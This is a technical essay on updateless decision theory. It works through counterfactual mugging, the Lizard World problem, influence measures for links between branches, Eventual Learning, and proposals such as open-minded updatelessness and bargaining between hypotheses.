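Suppose there are two possible worlds, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The agent watches a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time in A and 30% in B. The agent can then give up $1. In B, a counterparty generates an imaginary record of a thousand tosses using A's probabilities, and pays the agent G dollars if the agent would give up the $1 after seeing that record.

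Let A(r) and B(r) be the probabilities of a particular record r in the two worlds. A plan to give up $1 after r costs $1 whenever the agent really sees r, which has prior probability 0.99 · A(r) + 0.01 · B(r). It gains G if the world is B and the counterparty generates r, which has prior probability 0.01 · A(r). Giving up the $1 is therefore the better plan if

G > 99 + B(r) / A(r).

As the record favours A more strongly, the last term approaches zero and the threshold falls towards $99. No amount of evidence for A can take the threshold below $99 or raise it.

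For comparison, suppose there were no counterparty and the agent could pay $1 for a ticket worth G dollars in B. The table below shows how large G would have to be in each case if 70% of the tosses landed heads.

| Tosses seen | Probability of B after updating | G needed with the counterparty | G needed for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | $99.03 | $2,936 |
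| 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | $99.00 | $5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻¹⁴⁹ | $99.00 | about $10¹⁴⁹ |

Evidence quickly makes the ticket worthless to the agent, but it hardly affects the choice that involves the counterparty. In B, the counterparty considers each record exactly as often as A would produce it. A record that convinces the agent it is in A is therefore the kind the counterparty is likely to consider, so the agent can't treat it as a reason to keep the $1.

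The B branches keep their influence as the record grows, even though each becomes extremely improbable. After a thousand tosses, a typical record in B has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁵ even if B is the true world. But the counterparty pays no matter which record B produces, so the agent must add up all of B's histories, which together still have a prior probability of 0.01. The record the agent has seen is just as improbable, but the factor A(r) cancels because it appears in both the gain and the main part of the cost.

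The first ten tosses would count as evidence if the counterparty used them as they really fell in B and generated only the other 990. The agent's choice would then affect only branches that shared those ten tosses, so the agent could update on them before weighing A against B. If seven of the ten had landed heads, G would have to exceed about $2,935. The other 990 tosses would still barely change that threshold.

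When the counterparty generates the entire record, the branches it links may separate at the first toss, so the agent must use its original odds. Suppose G is $500. An agent that started with a probability of 0.01 for B has a threshold of $99, so it gives up the $1 after a typical record from A. An agent that started with 0.001 has a threshold of $999, so it keeps the $1. After seeing the same thousand tosses, both agents are practically certain that they are in A and will never receive the $500.

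## How much behaviour a link can control

In the example with a thousand tosses, the prior determined only one choice. An agent with a broad prior must also consider counterparties that reward or punish much more of its behaviour. The number of choices such a counterparty can control depends largely on how the rewards and punishments it gives vary with the agent's policy.

### Lizard World

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior allows for two places, Earth and Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They give the agent a large reward if its policy, leaving aside its response to their offer, matches an updating agent's. On Earth the agent meets Omega, whom an updating agent would refuse to pay.

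Let e be the prior probability of Lizard World and L the lizards' reward. With a fair coin, a plan to pay Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth, so the agent should plan to refuse if

e · L > (1 − e) · 4,950.

Demski sets e at one half, so any reward above $4,950 is enough. If e is 0.001, the reward must exceed 999 × $4,950, or about $4.95 million. If the lizards offer $5 million, the agent refuses Omega no matter how sure it has become that it is on Earth, because it gets that evidence only after the two worlds have separated.

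No-mega also rewarded agents for refusing Omega, but No-mega cared about one choice. The lizards care about everything the agent does on Earth.

A reader of the post doubted that this problem is special to updateless agents. An updating agent that strongly expects a god to reward it after death for never eating apples will not eat apples either. Demski replied that evidence can at least change an updating agent's opinion of such a god, whereas for an updateless agent only the lizards' prior probability matters. The reply holds for gods that affect what the agent sees. If a god does nothing until the agent dies, the updating agent has no evidence about it and also relies on its prior.

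Another reader pointed out that the prior may also contain anti-lizards, who punish what the lizards reward. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out, and still expected that an agent with a broad prior would often respond more to imagined alternatives than to what it knows about its own branch. Finding out how often requires a way to measure the links.

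### Influence measures

Diffractor (2024) proposes such a measure in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts about versions of UDT that a computer might be able to run. Suppose the agent has two actions at every history, 0 and 1, and let π(h) be the probability that its policy chooses action 1 at h. In the most general problem, each observation can depend on the whole policy in any way. If there are ten rounds with two possible observations in each, the agent acts at 1,023 histories and has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies. A full description of how observations depend on the policy would need a separate number for every policy at every history.

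Diffractor therefore begins with environments that are "locally affine". In these, the probability that the next observation after a history b is 1 rather than 0 is a constant plus a weighted sum of the agent's action probabilities:

Pr(1 after b) = c + Σ a(h) · π(h).

The weight a(h) does not depend on what the agent does at other histories. Its absolute value |a(h)| is the influence of h on b, and the influence measure of b is the list of these values for all h. An influence of 0.03 means that switching the action at h changes the probability of the next observation after b by three percentage points. Describing the ten-round problem now takes only about a million numbers, 1,024 for each of the 1,023 histories.

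For an example, suppose again that on tails Omega may ask for money by letter or by telephone. On heads, Omega picks one of the two methods at random and pays if the agent would have agreed to a request of that kind. The probability of payment after heads is then

½ · π(letter) + ½ · π(telephone),

which is affine, with an influence of one half for each choice. If Omega instead pays only when the agent would agree in both cases, the probability is π(letter) · π(telephone), which is not affine.

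### Comparing influence with probability

Suppose the agent's utility always lies between 0 and 1. Changing its action at h can change expected utility by at most P(h) through the branches that pass through h, and by roughly P(b) times the influence of h on b through the next observation after b. Diffractor's approximate test compares these two quantities. If P(h) is much larger, the agent's choice at h probably depends on what is good in its own branch, whereas if the second quantity is much larger, the link probably determines the choice.

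When b is the start of the agent's life, P(b) is one, so the test compares the probability of h with its influence on the first observation. Late in the agent's life, the history h has a tiny prior probability, so even a small influence on the first observation can exceed that probability.

The test is only a heuristic because it ignores how much is at stake on each side. In the original form of counterfactual mugging, the choice on tails has an influence of one on Omega's prize after heads. With a prior of 0.05 on heads, the test compares 0.05 × 1 with the 0.95 probability of tails, so the agent should apparently refuse. But on average, paying gains $500 from heads and loses $95 from tails, so it is the better plan. Multiplying the influence side by 100, the ratio of Omega's prize to the agent's payment, corrects the mistake.

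### Why an event cannot be sensitive to everything

In an affine environment, the policy's total influence on any one event is limited. Let f(π) = c + Σ a(h) · π(h) be the probability of some event, such as a counterparty paying a prize. Because f is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1 for every possible policy.

Consider the policy that takes action 1 wherever a(h) is positive and action 0 everywhere else. It gives the event a probability of c plus the sum of all the positive weights. The opposite policy gives it a probability of c plus the sum of all the negative weights. The difference between these two probabilities is Σ |a(h)|, and two probabilities can differ by at most one. Therefore

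Σ |a(h)| ≤ 1.

An event can thus depend on two choices with an influence of one half each, or on a hundred choices with 0.01 each, but it cannot depend heavily on all hundred.

This limits how often the agent should expect to reach a history where the link outweighs its own branch. Fix a policy, and let B be the set of histories whose influence on the event is at least as large as their own probability. Each history in B adds P(h) to the expected number of visits to B, so that number is

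Σ P(h) ≤ Σ |a(h)| ≤ 1,

where both sums run over B. The agent therefore expects to visit at most one such history in its entire life, however long it lives.

The bound rises with the stakes. If the prize can be worth up to K times what the agent gives up at a history, the relevant set contains every history where K times the influence is at least P(h), and the expected number of visits is at most K. For example, a single prize of $10,000 can justify up to 100 sacrifices of $100 each on average. There is no limit on this number if the prize can be arbitrarily large.

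The bound is also an average under the prior, so results can be much worse in branches with low prior probability. Suppose the agent watches a fair coin, and a prize depends on its action after one head with weight 1/2, after two heads in a row with weight 1/4, after three with weight 1/8, and so on. The weights add up to one, so the bound holds. But each weight equals the probability of its history, so an agent that sees only heads is in B in every round.

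More generally, suppose the prior gives the true world a weight of w. Every history is then at least w times as probable under the prior as in the true world, so the expected number of visits to B in the true world is at most 1/w. If w is one in a million, the limit is a million visits. The limit still depends on w even if the agent has long been certain which world it is in.

### Outgrowing early commitments

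An agent can outgrow its early commitments without escaping them completely. Diffractor suggests asking that it defer to them less and less often. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the successive histories along one endless course of observations, and let m(hᵢ) be the influence of hᵢ on what happens after some fixed history b. The condition is that the average

(1/n) · Σ m(hᵢ) / P(hᵢ), summed over the first n histories,

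approaches zero as n grows, for every b and every endless course. Each round in which the influence is at least as large as the probability adds one or more to the sum, so the share of such rounds must also approach zero.

This allows infinitely many exceptions. If the ratio is one in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero in all others, the link outweighs the agent's own branch in 10 of the first 100 rounds and 100 of the first 10,000, so the agent never stops deferring but does so in a shrinking share of rounds.

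The coin example violates the condition if it must hold on every course, because the ratio is one in every round of an endless run of heads. Diffractor also mentions a weaker version, which only requires the condition to hold with probability one, and this follows from the bound. Each history h contributes P(h) × m(h)/P(h) = m(h) to the expected total of the ratios, so that expected total is at most one. The actual total is therefore finite with probability one, and dividing it by n gives an average that goes to zero. An endless run of heads has probability zero, so it doesn't violate the weaker version.

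Even the strict version doesn't guarantee that the agent's choices stop depending on its prior, because it covers only one event at a time. In the weekly game, where one coin toss settles all of Omega's requests, each week's prize on heads is a separate event that depends only on the agent's choice in the same week on tails. For any one prize, the ratio is zero in every week but one, so the condition holds. The agent still pays forever, because every week brings another prize. Detecting this requires adding up the influences on all events, weighted by the events' probabilities. Diffractor acknowledges that the full calculation requires this sum and calls it a mess. In the weekly game with an even prior, the sum is one half every week, the same as the probability of tails, so the link never weakens relative to the agent's own branch.

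### All-or-nothing prizes

The bound of one depends on the affine form, and a counterparty can break it by requiring perfect compliance. Suppose an agent sees 17 tosses of a fair coin and can then either comply with the counterparty's wishes or take 100 units of utility. There are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible sequences. In another branch, the counterparty offers a prize whose expected value under the agent's prior is 0.001.

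With a proportional prize, the agent's chance of receiving it equals the share of the 131,072 records after which the agent would comply. With an all-or-nothing prize, the agent receives it only if it would comply after every record. In both cases, suppose the agent plans to comply after every record and is considering a change to that plan.

| Change of plan | Gain before the tosses | Loss if the prize is proportional | Loss if it is all-or-nothing |
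|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 100 after one record | 0.00076 | 0.0000000076 | 0.001 |
| Take the 100 after two records | 0.00153 | 0.000000015 | 0.001 |
| Take the 100 after every record | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The gain from changing one action is small because each record has a prior probability of 1/131,072. With 16 tosses, the gain would be 0.00153, and the change would be worthwhile even against the all-or-nothing prize. With 17 tosses, no single change is worthwhile, but changing two actions is, and changing all of them gains 100 units for a loss of a thousandth of a unit.

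When the agent complies everywhere, each of its 131,072 choices has an influence of one on the all-or-nothing prize, because any change forfeits it, so the influences add up to 131,072 instead of one. For environments that are not affine, Diffractor uses an affine approximation that is accurate near a chosen policy. Near full compliance, this approximation subtracts one from the probability of the prize for every record after which the agent disobeys. Two such records give a probability of −1, so the proof of the bound does not apply, because it requires f to stay between 0 and 1.

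Some counterparties fall between these two cases because they check a few choices together. When the probability of the prize is a polynomial in the agent's choices, its degree d is the largest number of choices multiplied together in any term. Filmus, Hatami and colleagues (2014), in *On the sum of the L1 influences of bounded functions*, proved a theorem which implies that, starting from any deterministic policy, the effects of changing each choice separately add up to at most d². For d = 1 this is the bound above, and for any fixed d the bound does not grow with the number of histories. A counterparty that picks three records at random and pays if the agent would comply after all three has a polynomial of degree three, so the effects add up to at most nine. Starting from full compliance, they add up to exactly three. The all-or-nothing prize has degree 131,072, so the theorem hardly restricts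 it.

### Changing one action or the whole plan

Whether the all-or-nothing prize keeps the agent complying depends on how the agent searches for a policy. An agent that considers each action separately, expecting to comply everywhere else, finds no improvement and keeps complying, so it gives up a certain 100 units for a prize worth 0.001. An agent that compares whole policies takes the 100 units after every record. The first agent follows the version of UDT that Dai proposed in 2009, and the second follows the corrected version, UDT 1.1. The game with red and green buttons is a smaller example of the same difference.

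Searching for the best whole policy is rarely practical, since even ten rounds of yes-or-no observations allow 2¹⁰²³ policies. Diffractor therefore proposes improving a policy in small steps, each slightly raising the probability of actions that increase expected utility. Diffractor expects this to work well in practice because a policy can improve in so many directions. With the all-or-nothing prize, however, each of the 131,072 possible steps lowers expected utility for an agent that starts at full compliance.

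The agent does escape if it doubts its own obedience enough. Taking the 100 after one record gains 0.00076, while complying gains the prize, worth 0.001, only if the agent would also comply after all the other records. If it thinks the chance of that is below about 76%, taking the 100 is better. Independent lapses after only about two records in a million would bring the chance that low.

For an agent that chooses whole policies, a simple argument limits what any prize can cost it. Let W(π) be the expected utility of a policy apart from the prize, q(π) the chance that the policy wins the prize in the branch where the counterparty exists, and V the prize's expected value under the prior if the agent is sure to win it there. Let π\* be the ex ante optimal policy and π′ the policy that would be best if there were no prize. Since π\* is at least as good as π′ overall,

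W(π′) − W(π\*) ≤ V · [q(π\*) − q(π′)] ≤ V.

The left side is what the agent gives up for the prize, and it is never more than V, the prize's worth in advance. This limit doesn't require the prize to be proportional, so it holds even for an all-or-nothing prize, which can break the bound on influences.

The lizards' offer of $5 million, at a prior probability of 0.001, is worth $5,000. Refusing one game with Omega costs 0.999 × $4,950, or about $4,945, so the agent refuses it. Now suppose Omega offers two separate games on Earth, each with its own coin, and the lizards reward only agents that would refuse both. Refusing both would cost about $9,890, so the agent pays Omega in both games and gives up the lizards' reward. An agent that changes one action at a time could still get stuck refusing both, because agreeing to one game would gain about $4,945 but forfeit $5,000.

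The limit applies to the value the agent gives up, so the number of choices controlled can still be large. If Omega offered a thousand games worth $4 each, refusing them all would cost $3,996, and the lizards would control all thousand choices. The limit is also weak in a world with a low prior probability. If Earth had a prior of one in a million, a prize worth $5,000 in advance could justify giving up as much as $5 billion on Earth, because each dollar there would count for only a millionth of a dollar in the plan.

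In the discussion of the post, Demski considers lizards that reward behaviour in many worlds besides Earth. If utility has an upper limit, the lizards can offer only a limited reward, which arguably leaves less of it to influence what the agent does on Earth. Demski adds that this may not help if the lizards reward only agents that refuse counterfactual muggings in every world. The prize would again be all-or-nothing, and it could trap an agent that reconsiders one action at a time. But an agent that compares whole policies would have to add up its losses from refusing in every world, so each further world makes the lizards' offer less attractive.

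### The Surprise Game

Even when the probability of every observation is affine, expected utility may not be. Diffractor illustrates this with the Surprise Game, in which the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights.

Both probabilities are simply p. But the agent wins only if it fights and the monster is unprepared, which has probability p(1 − p), so its expected utility is

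0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The expected reward peaks at 9/16 (about 0.56), when the agent fights with probability p = 1/4. Always taking the safe reward gives 0.5, and always fighting gives 0. As p increases, the expected reward changes at a rate of 0.5 − 2p, so fighting slightly more often helps when p is below 1/4 and hurts when p is above it. Because this effect depends on p, no fixed number measures how much the choice matters.

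With two histories, the best action at one can depend entirely on the plan for the other. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent meets the monster in a valley or on a hill, and the monster is prepared in each place with the probability that the agent would fight in the other. If the agent fights with probability v in the valley and u on the hill, its expected utility is

0.5 + 0.25v + 0.25u − vu.

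The best plans are to always fight in one place and never in the other, which gives 0.75. In the valley, the agent should fight if it would fight on the hill less than a quarter of the time, and take the safe reward if it would fight there more often. The valley's influence on the monster's preparation on the hill is one under every policy, so this measure alone does not determine whether the agent should fight in the valley.

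## Whether lasting dependence on the prior is a defect

When a link between branches never weakens, two updateless agents with different priors can see the same evidence and act differently forever. Some people think planning in advance ought to have this result, and others call it a failure to learn. Most of the arguments come from Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) and the discussion that followed it. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote part of the piece as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of the standard theory.

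### The case for accepting it

The defender mainly argues that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own branch only for a good reason. It pays Omega on tails because, before the toss, the chance of winning $10,000 was worth more than the risk of losing $100. When it sees tails, the agent learns that it lost the gamble, but not that the gamble was a bad one. One reader of the essay compares this with an ordinary bet that nobody can enforce. The loser gains nothing by paying, but the winner would have expected to be paid.

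The defender also argues that an agent that updates would want to stop updating. If such an agent hears about Omega's game before the toss, it knows that it will refuse to pay on tails, so the game is worth nothing to it. A binding contract to pay would raise the game's value to $4,950. The agent would therefore give up almost that much for the contract, while an updateless agent would pay on tails without one.

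This second argument is sound for Omega's game, but it doesn't justify going back to an old prior. An agent that binds itself uses the beliefs it has at that moment. If it already knows that it lives on Earth, it will ignore the lizards who reward refusal and bind itself to pay Omega. Wanting to bind itself is therefore a reason to stop updating from now on, with its current posterior as the new prior.

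The defender replies that an agent must trust its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski answers that this holds only against alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice can believe that Bob's probabilities, or her own future ones, are better than her present ones without knowing what they are. She trusts Bob's probability for X in this way if P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y, which means that on learning Bob's probability is y, she would adopt y herself. The defender replies that Alice can treat Bob's probabilities as one more observation and plan for every value they might take. Demski objects that her beliefs may be too small to model all the beliefs she could come to hold.

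### Odd hypotheses in a broad prior

Demski's case against the dependence begins with a more realistic agent, which would start with vague beliefs and gather evidence until it was confident that it was playing Omega's game. The usual analysis instead gives the agent a prior that already matches the story. That analysis applies to the more realistic agent only if nothing else in its original prior affects the choice.

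Demski finds this implausible. To learn what world it is in, an agent needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate. Some of those worlds will contain lizards or other beings that reward the agent for what it does in other worlds, and evidence that the agent is on Earth will not reduce their influence. Demski argues that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good.

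Dai replied with the comparison to the updating agent that gives up apples to please a god. Dai also replied that a reasonable prior, whatever that means exactly, would give such gods a low probability. Dai thinks UDT handles the weekly mugging correctly, too. Dai sees working out what priors should contain as part of philosophy, and thinks the answer may not be entirely subjective.

A reasonable prior can solve the problem, but it must keep the product of probability and reward small, not just the probability. This is easier if utility has an upper limit. Lizards with a prior probability of one in a billion would have to offer about $4.95 trillion to stop the agent paying Omega, but a hypothesis in which they offer that much need not be much more complicated than one in which they offer $5.

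Demski thinks that updateless agents have the worse version of the problem, because three remedies that help an updating agent do not help them:

- Evidence can count against a hypothesis. If a god is supposed to strike apple-eaters with lightning half the time, ten unharmed apple-eaters divide the odds on that god by 1,024.
- A preference for simple hypotheses usually makes an updating agent take up strange ideas only when the evidence supports them. It has no particular tendency to exclude lizards.
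- A trainer can tell an updating agent that its estimates of value are wrong. Such feedback doesn't lower the lizards' prior weight.

The updating agent's problem is limited to hypotheses its evidence can't test, while an updateless agent can also be swayed by hypotheses its evidence has refuted. Dai's solution may work for both agents, but it requires more of the updateless agent's prior.

### Two conditions for learning

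Demski proposes two conditions that would count as learning. The first, Learning-UDT, is the one that updateless agents meet automatically when branches are not linked. It requires that, for every n, all of the agent's decisions from some point on are best according to Pₙ, the prior updated on the first n observations. This includes the original prior P₀, so the agent must also end up doing what P₀ recommends.

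The second condition, Eventual Learning, changes the decision rule. At time t, the agent follows the plan that is best under P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without bound. The agent may use far less evidence than it has, but it eventually takes every observation into account.

The weekly mugging on a single coin separates the two. Suppose the agent has an even prior and learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails. Paying every week is optimal under P₀, while refusing is optimal under P₁ and all later distributions. No agent can do both, so no agent with this prior can satisfy Learning-UDT. If the prior probability of heads were below 1/101, refusing would be optimal under P₀ too, and an updateless agent would satisfy the condition.

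Eventual Learning is possible with any prior. If f(t) is t/10 rounded down, the agent uses P₀ for the first nine weeks, then switches to P₁ in the tenth and stops paying. Over a hundred weeks, three agents with even priors compare as follows.

| Agent | Weeks in which it pays | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
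| Eventual Learning, f(t) = t/10 | 9 | −$900 | $90,000 | $44,550 |
| Updateless | 100 | −$10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |

The definition also allows f(t) = t, which describes an ordinary updating agent. Demski wants a slower rate, so that an agent facing a new toss each week learns to pay. When Omega asks for money, the lagging agent has learned from many earlier tosses but has not yet updated on the latest one.

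Demski intends the Eventual Learning condition to show that standard UDT can fail to learn in a way that seems bad, even though people who apply UDT to particular problems assume that the agent has learned which problem it faces. Demski does not claim that rational agents must satisfy the condition.

The other way to get learning is to keep the decision rule and choose a prior that limits the links between branches, as Diffractor's conditions on influence do. The imaginary defender objects that unless reality also limits those links, this amounts to advising agents to be deluded. Demski concedes for now that nothing in reality forbids lizards or endless muggings, but suggests two partial defences. First, learning theorists already assume that the environment contains no fatal traps, because an agent that exploring might destroy can't explore safely. Second, an agent with finite computing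 power can believe in only finitely many specific links at a time, which may limit the links without any further assumption.

### What eventual updating gives up

In the table, the Eventual Learning agent forgoes $450,450 of the updateless agent's expected winnings. It can do even worse if, on heads, Omega pays only agents that would have paid in all hundred weeks. An agent that doesn't foresee its own change of mind will then hand over $900 on tails, and would have received nothing on heads.

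In a comment on the essay, Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, sides with the imaginary defender and says he thinks no general theory can avoid such losses. In his view, an agent can be harmed by what it learns if it updates, but is stuck with its prior forever if it doesn't. He argues that no rule can separate safe updates from dangerous ones for every prior, because somebody might punish an agent for any update, including a change of mind about which beliefs it endorses.

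Demski replies that an agent can accept Omega's offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, and so get part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any one branch. Soto answers that this divides the decisions between two policies without removing the conflict in any single decision. Demski is right that the two views are compatible, because an agent facing many requests can choose a mixture even though the conflict remains in each one.

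The mixture still needs a justification. If p is the prior probability of heads, paying in k of the hundred weeks is worth k × [10,000p − 100(1 − p)]. This is highest at k = 0 or k = 100, unless p is exactly 1/101. So when money has constant value, no single prior makes stopping after nine weeks better than every alternative.

Soto would rather study the particular situation humans are in than look for a general solution. That means asking which ways of learning from people are safe, which features of our environment suggest that an update is harmless, and which possible worlds we are willing to give up. Demski accepts that theory needs simplifying assumptions, but expects its main results to hold as the assumptions become more realistic.

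### A mugging on a digit of pi

One proposed compromise treats mathematical facts differently from physical ones. The test case is a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post that builds on a problem of Dai's, describes an AI that must write a successor. Omega will ask the successor for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega will pay $10,000 if the successor would have paid had the digit been even. The AI can't calculate the digit and gives each parity a probability of one half, but the successor will be able to calculate it easily.

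The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept, so it writes a successor that pays. To agree with its maker, the successor must keep the maker's old probabilities for mathematical statements, even though paying looks to the successor like handing over money because 2 + 2 = 4.

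*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts this result. It suggests that the right theory would pay in the mugging but calculate the digit if offered a straightforward bet on it. An updateless agent treats a coin toss the same way, ignoring the result in one problem and using it in another.

Commenters on the earlier post raised two main objections. One is that the game may not be well defined, because if the digit is odd, nobody can say what the agent would have done after correctly proving it even. As a suggested answer, Omega could look for proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and rely on the shorter proof. Another commenter asked why an agent should lose its prize merely because the digit itself has a very short proof.

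The second objection is that a proof differs from a coin toss because the agent learns from the proof which worlds are possible, rather than where it is among them. On this view, learning the digit changes how the agent should value the whole plan, and it should probably refuse to pay.

In a December 2025 comment on Demski's essay, Kosoy agrees that an agent can't both learn and remain perfectly faithful to its prior, because learning means eventually disregarding worlds that turned out not to exist. Kosoy, too, would treat physical and logical facts differently, with the agent keeping its prior for physics but learning about logic. Taken at face value, this means the agent keeps paying when the mugging depends on a coin toss but eventually refuses when it depends on a digit of pi. Kosoy has a formal criterion for such an agent and believes it implies something like Eventual Learning, but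 has not yet proved this.

An agent of this kind never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it refuses some muggings it would have agreed to before it did the calculation. Logical and physical facts can also be hard to separate. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagines a physical fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who can't solve the problem is ignorant of both facts for the same reason. Whether the agent lives among lizards or on Earth is also a physical question, so learning about logic alone would not stop the lizard world from influencing its choices.

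Another reason not to keep one's earliest beliefs about mathematics is that a plan based on them could be close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues consider logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them by further computation. A logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything.

Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want instead with a mugging that uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may pay $100. In version A, Omega bases that decision on what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. In version B, Omega averages over all the practice tosses the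 agent might have seen, and the agent should pay no matter which ones it saw. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, acting on them whenever the counterparty also takes them into account. They don't yet know how to build such an agent, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

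An agent may also have a bad prior because it never thought of an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that such an agent should revise its prior when it thinks of the possibility. The agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it is now aware of, and then follows whichever available plan is best under that prior.

Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent moves first, but it foresees her policy perfectly and chooses its best response to it. Alice gets 0 if the opponent swerves and she dares, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if they crash. She plans to dare whatever happens, expecting this to make the opponent swerve.

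Instead, the opponent dares. Alice now considers for the first time that some opponents are crazy and dare against everyone. Suppose she decides that she should have given this possibility a probability of one half from the start. Always daring would then have been worth −5 and swerving after a dare −1, so she swerves, whereas an agent that kept its original plan would crash.

Alice has seen her opponent dare but has not updated on it. If she decided that the right prior for a crazy opponent was 0.05, always daring would be worth −0.5, and she would keep daring. She would do so even though she could be certain that she was about to crash, since a normal opponent would have foreseen her choice and swerved. Open-minded agents still depend on a prior, although they can replace it with a better one.

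Opponents can also take advantage of this flexibility. If Alice's revised prior is one half, a normal opponent can dare so that she thinks of crazy opponents, swerves, and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the best plan under its revised prior, and they prefer the best plan. In the discussion of *open minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent loses no expected value under the prior it now thinks it should have had.

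The same agent might still want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues mention three possible reasons: revising plans may take too much computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs it would now reject, or others may respond better to a fixed policy because it is easier to predict.

In a comment on Demski's essay, one of the three adds that the agent can also revise its prior by reflecting on how to set priors. Neither kind of revision lets ordinary evidence end a hypothesis's influence on the agent's choices. An agent that has considered the lizards and still thinks their original probability was right will continue to obey them.

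### Learning which prior is right

Demski would go further and let an agent learn which prior is correct. Suppose people know exactly what they value and want to build an updateless AI, but can't tell whether P₁ or P₂ better represents their beliefs (here these are rival priors, not successive updates). The AI will be able to find out. If planning with equal weight on both priors could lead to a catastrophe by the standards of P₁, people would want the AI to learn which is right and discard the other. Demski argues that humans are in this position, since they are unsure which prior they should endorse.

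One reader doubted that this requires any departure from UDT. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless AI will do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100. If it has no time to calculate, it will open neither.

In reply, Demski returns to the AI that may be in rainbow-world or puppy-world. Earlier, the best plan was to make whatever was valuable in the world the AI saw. Now suppose each hypothesis about value also counts what the AI would make in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". If rainbows are what matters, rainbows in either world are worth 100, and if puppies are what matters, puppies in either world are worth 90.

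| Plan | Value if rainbows matter | Value if puppies matter | Expected value with an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Match the world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The AI now makes rainbows even when it sees that puppies are what matters. The value of matching the world is always exactly halfway between that of making rainbows everywhere and that of making puppies everywhere, so matching is never better than both. The AI makes rainbows everywhere if the prior probability that rainbows matter is above 9/19 (about 0.47), and puppies everywhere if it is below that. Priors that are nosy in this way would also stop an updateless AI from discarding the wrong prior.

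The reply shows that standard UDT can't be relied on to learn values or priors. Demski's alternative still needs a standard for which prior is correct. The suggested standard for a coin is frequentist. A toss is fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses with about half heads and no pattern the agent could exploit. It is much less clear which series Lizard World would belong to.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

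Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that the agent's plan could result from a bargain between hypotheses, each seeking a plan that does well if that hypothesis is true. The agreed plan could still be the best one under some prior, but the bargain would determine that prior's weights, which might not assign one half to each side of a fair coin.

Demski's example with five requests and $500 shows how this could happen. The bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth on heads and on tails, so the agent makes two payments. If it could also pay part of a request, it would make 2.475 payments, ending with $25,250 on heads and $252.50 on tails. A 1% gain on one side offsets a 1% loss on the other, so at these amounts a dollar on tails counts as much as $100 on heads. This corresponds to a weight of 1/101 on heads, the prior at which an agent is indifferent to paying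 Omega.

The bargain therefore justifies paying a few times and then stopping, which no fixed prior did when every dollar had the same value. As a reader of the essay noted, a single request with higher stakes would raise the same issue.

Bargaining could also reduce the influence of Lizard World. Demski asks whether a fair bargain could mostly ignore hypotheses as greedy if they posit too many links to other branches. Nobody has worked this out, and bargaining is difficult even in Omega's original game, because the tails branch only loses by paying and the heads branch has nothing to offer in return. The payment would have to be part of some larger agreement.

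### The prior as a measure of caring

On another reading, the prior describes how much the agent cares about each possible world. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI's prior over physics as its creator's arbitrary "degrees of caring". Demski and colleagues similarly mention that UDT can be seen as maximising the total welfare of an agent's possible selves.

We can't distinguish the two readings by the agent's choices, because a plan's expected utility depends only on the product of each world's probability and the utility the agent gets there. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.005 but values everything on heads 199 times as much will choose the same plans as an agent with an even prior and ordinary values.

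If the weights express caring, lasting dependence on them is no more a defect than lasting dependence on the agent's goals. Two agents that respond differently to Omega after seeing tails agree on all the facts but care to different degrees about what would have happened on heads, so evidence about the coin can't show that either is wrong.

This answers the charge of ignoring evidence, but it doesn't show that an agent should go on caring in the same way. An agent could instead care only about worlds that fit what it has seen, and would then behave like an updating agent. Or it could care slightly less about the other worlds. If Omega asked for $100 on tails and offered $101 on heads, an agent with an even prior would refuse if it cared just 1% less about the heads branch.

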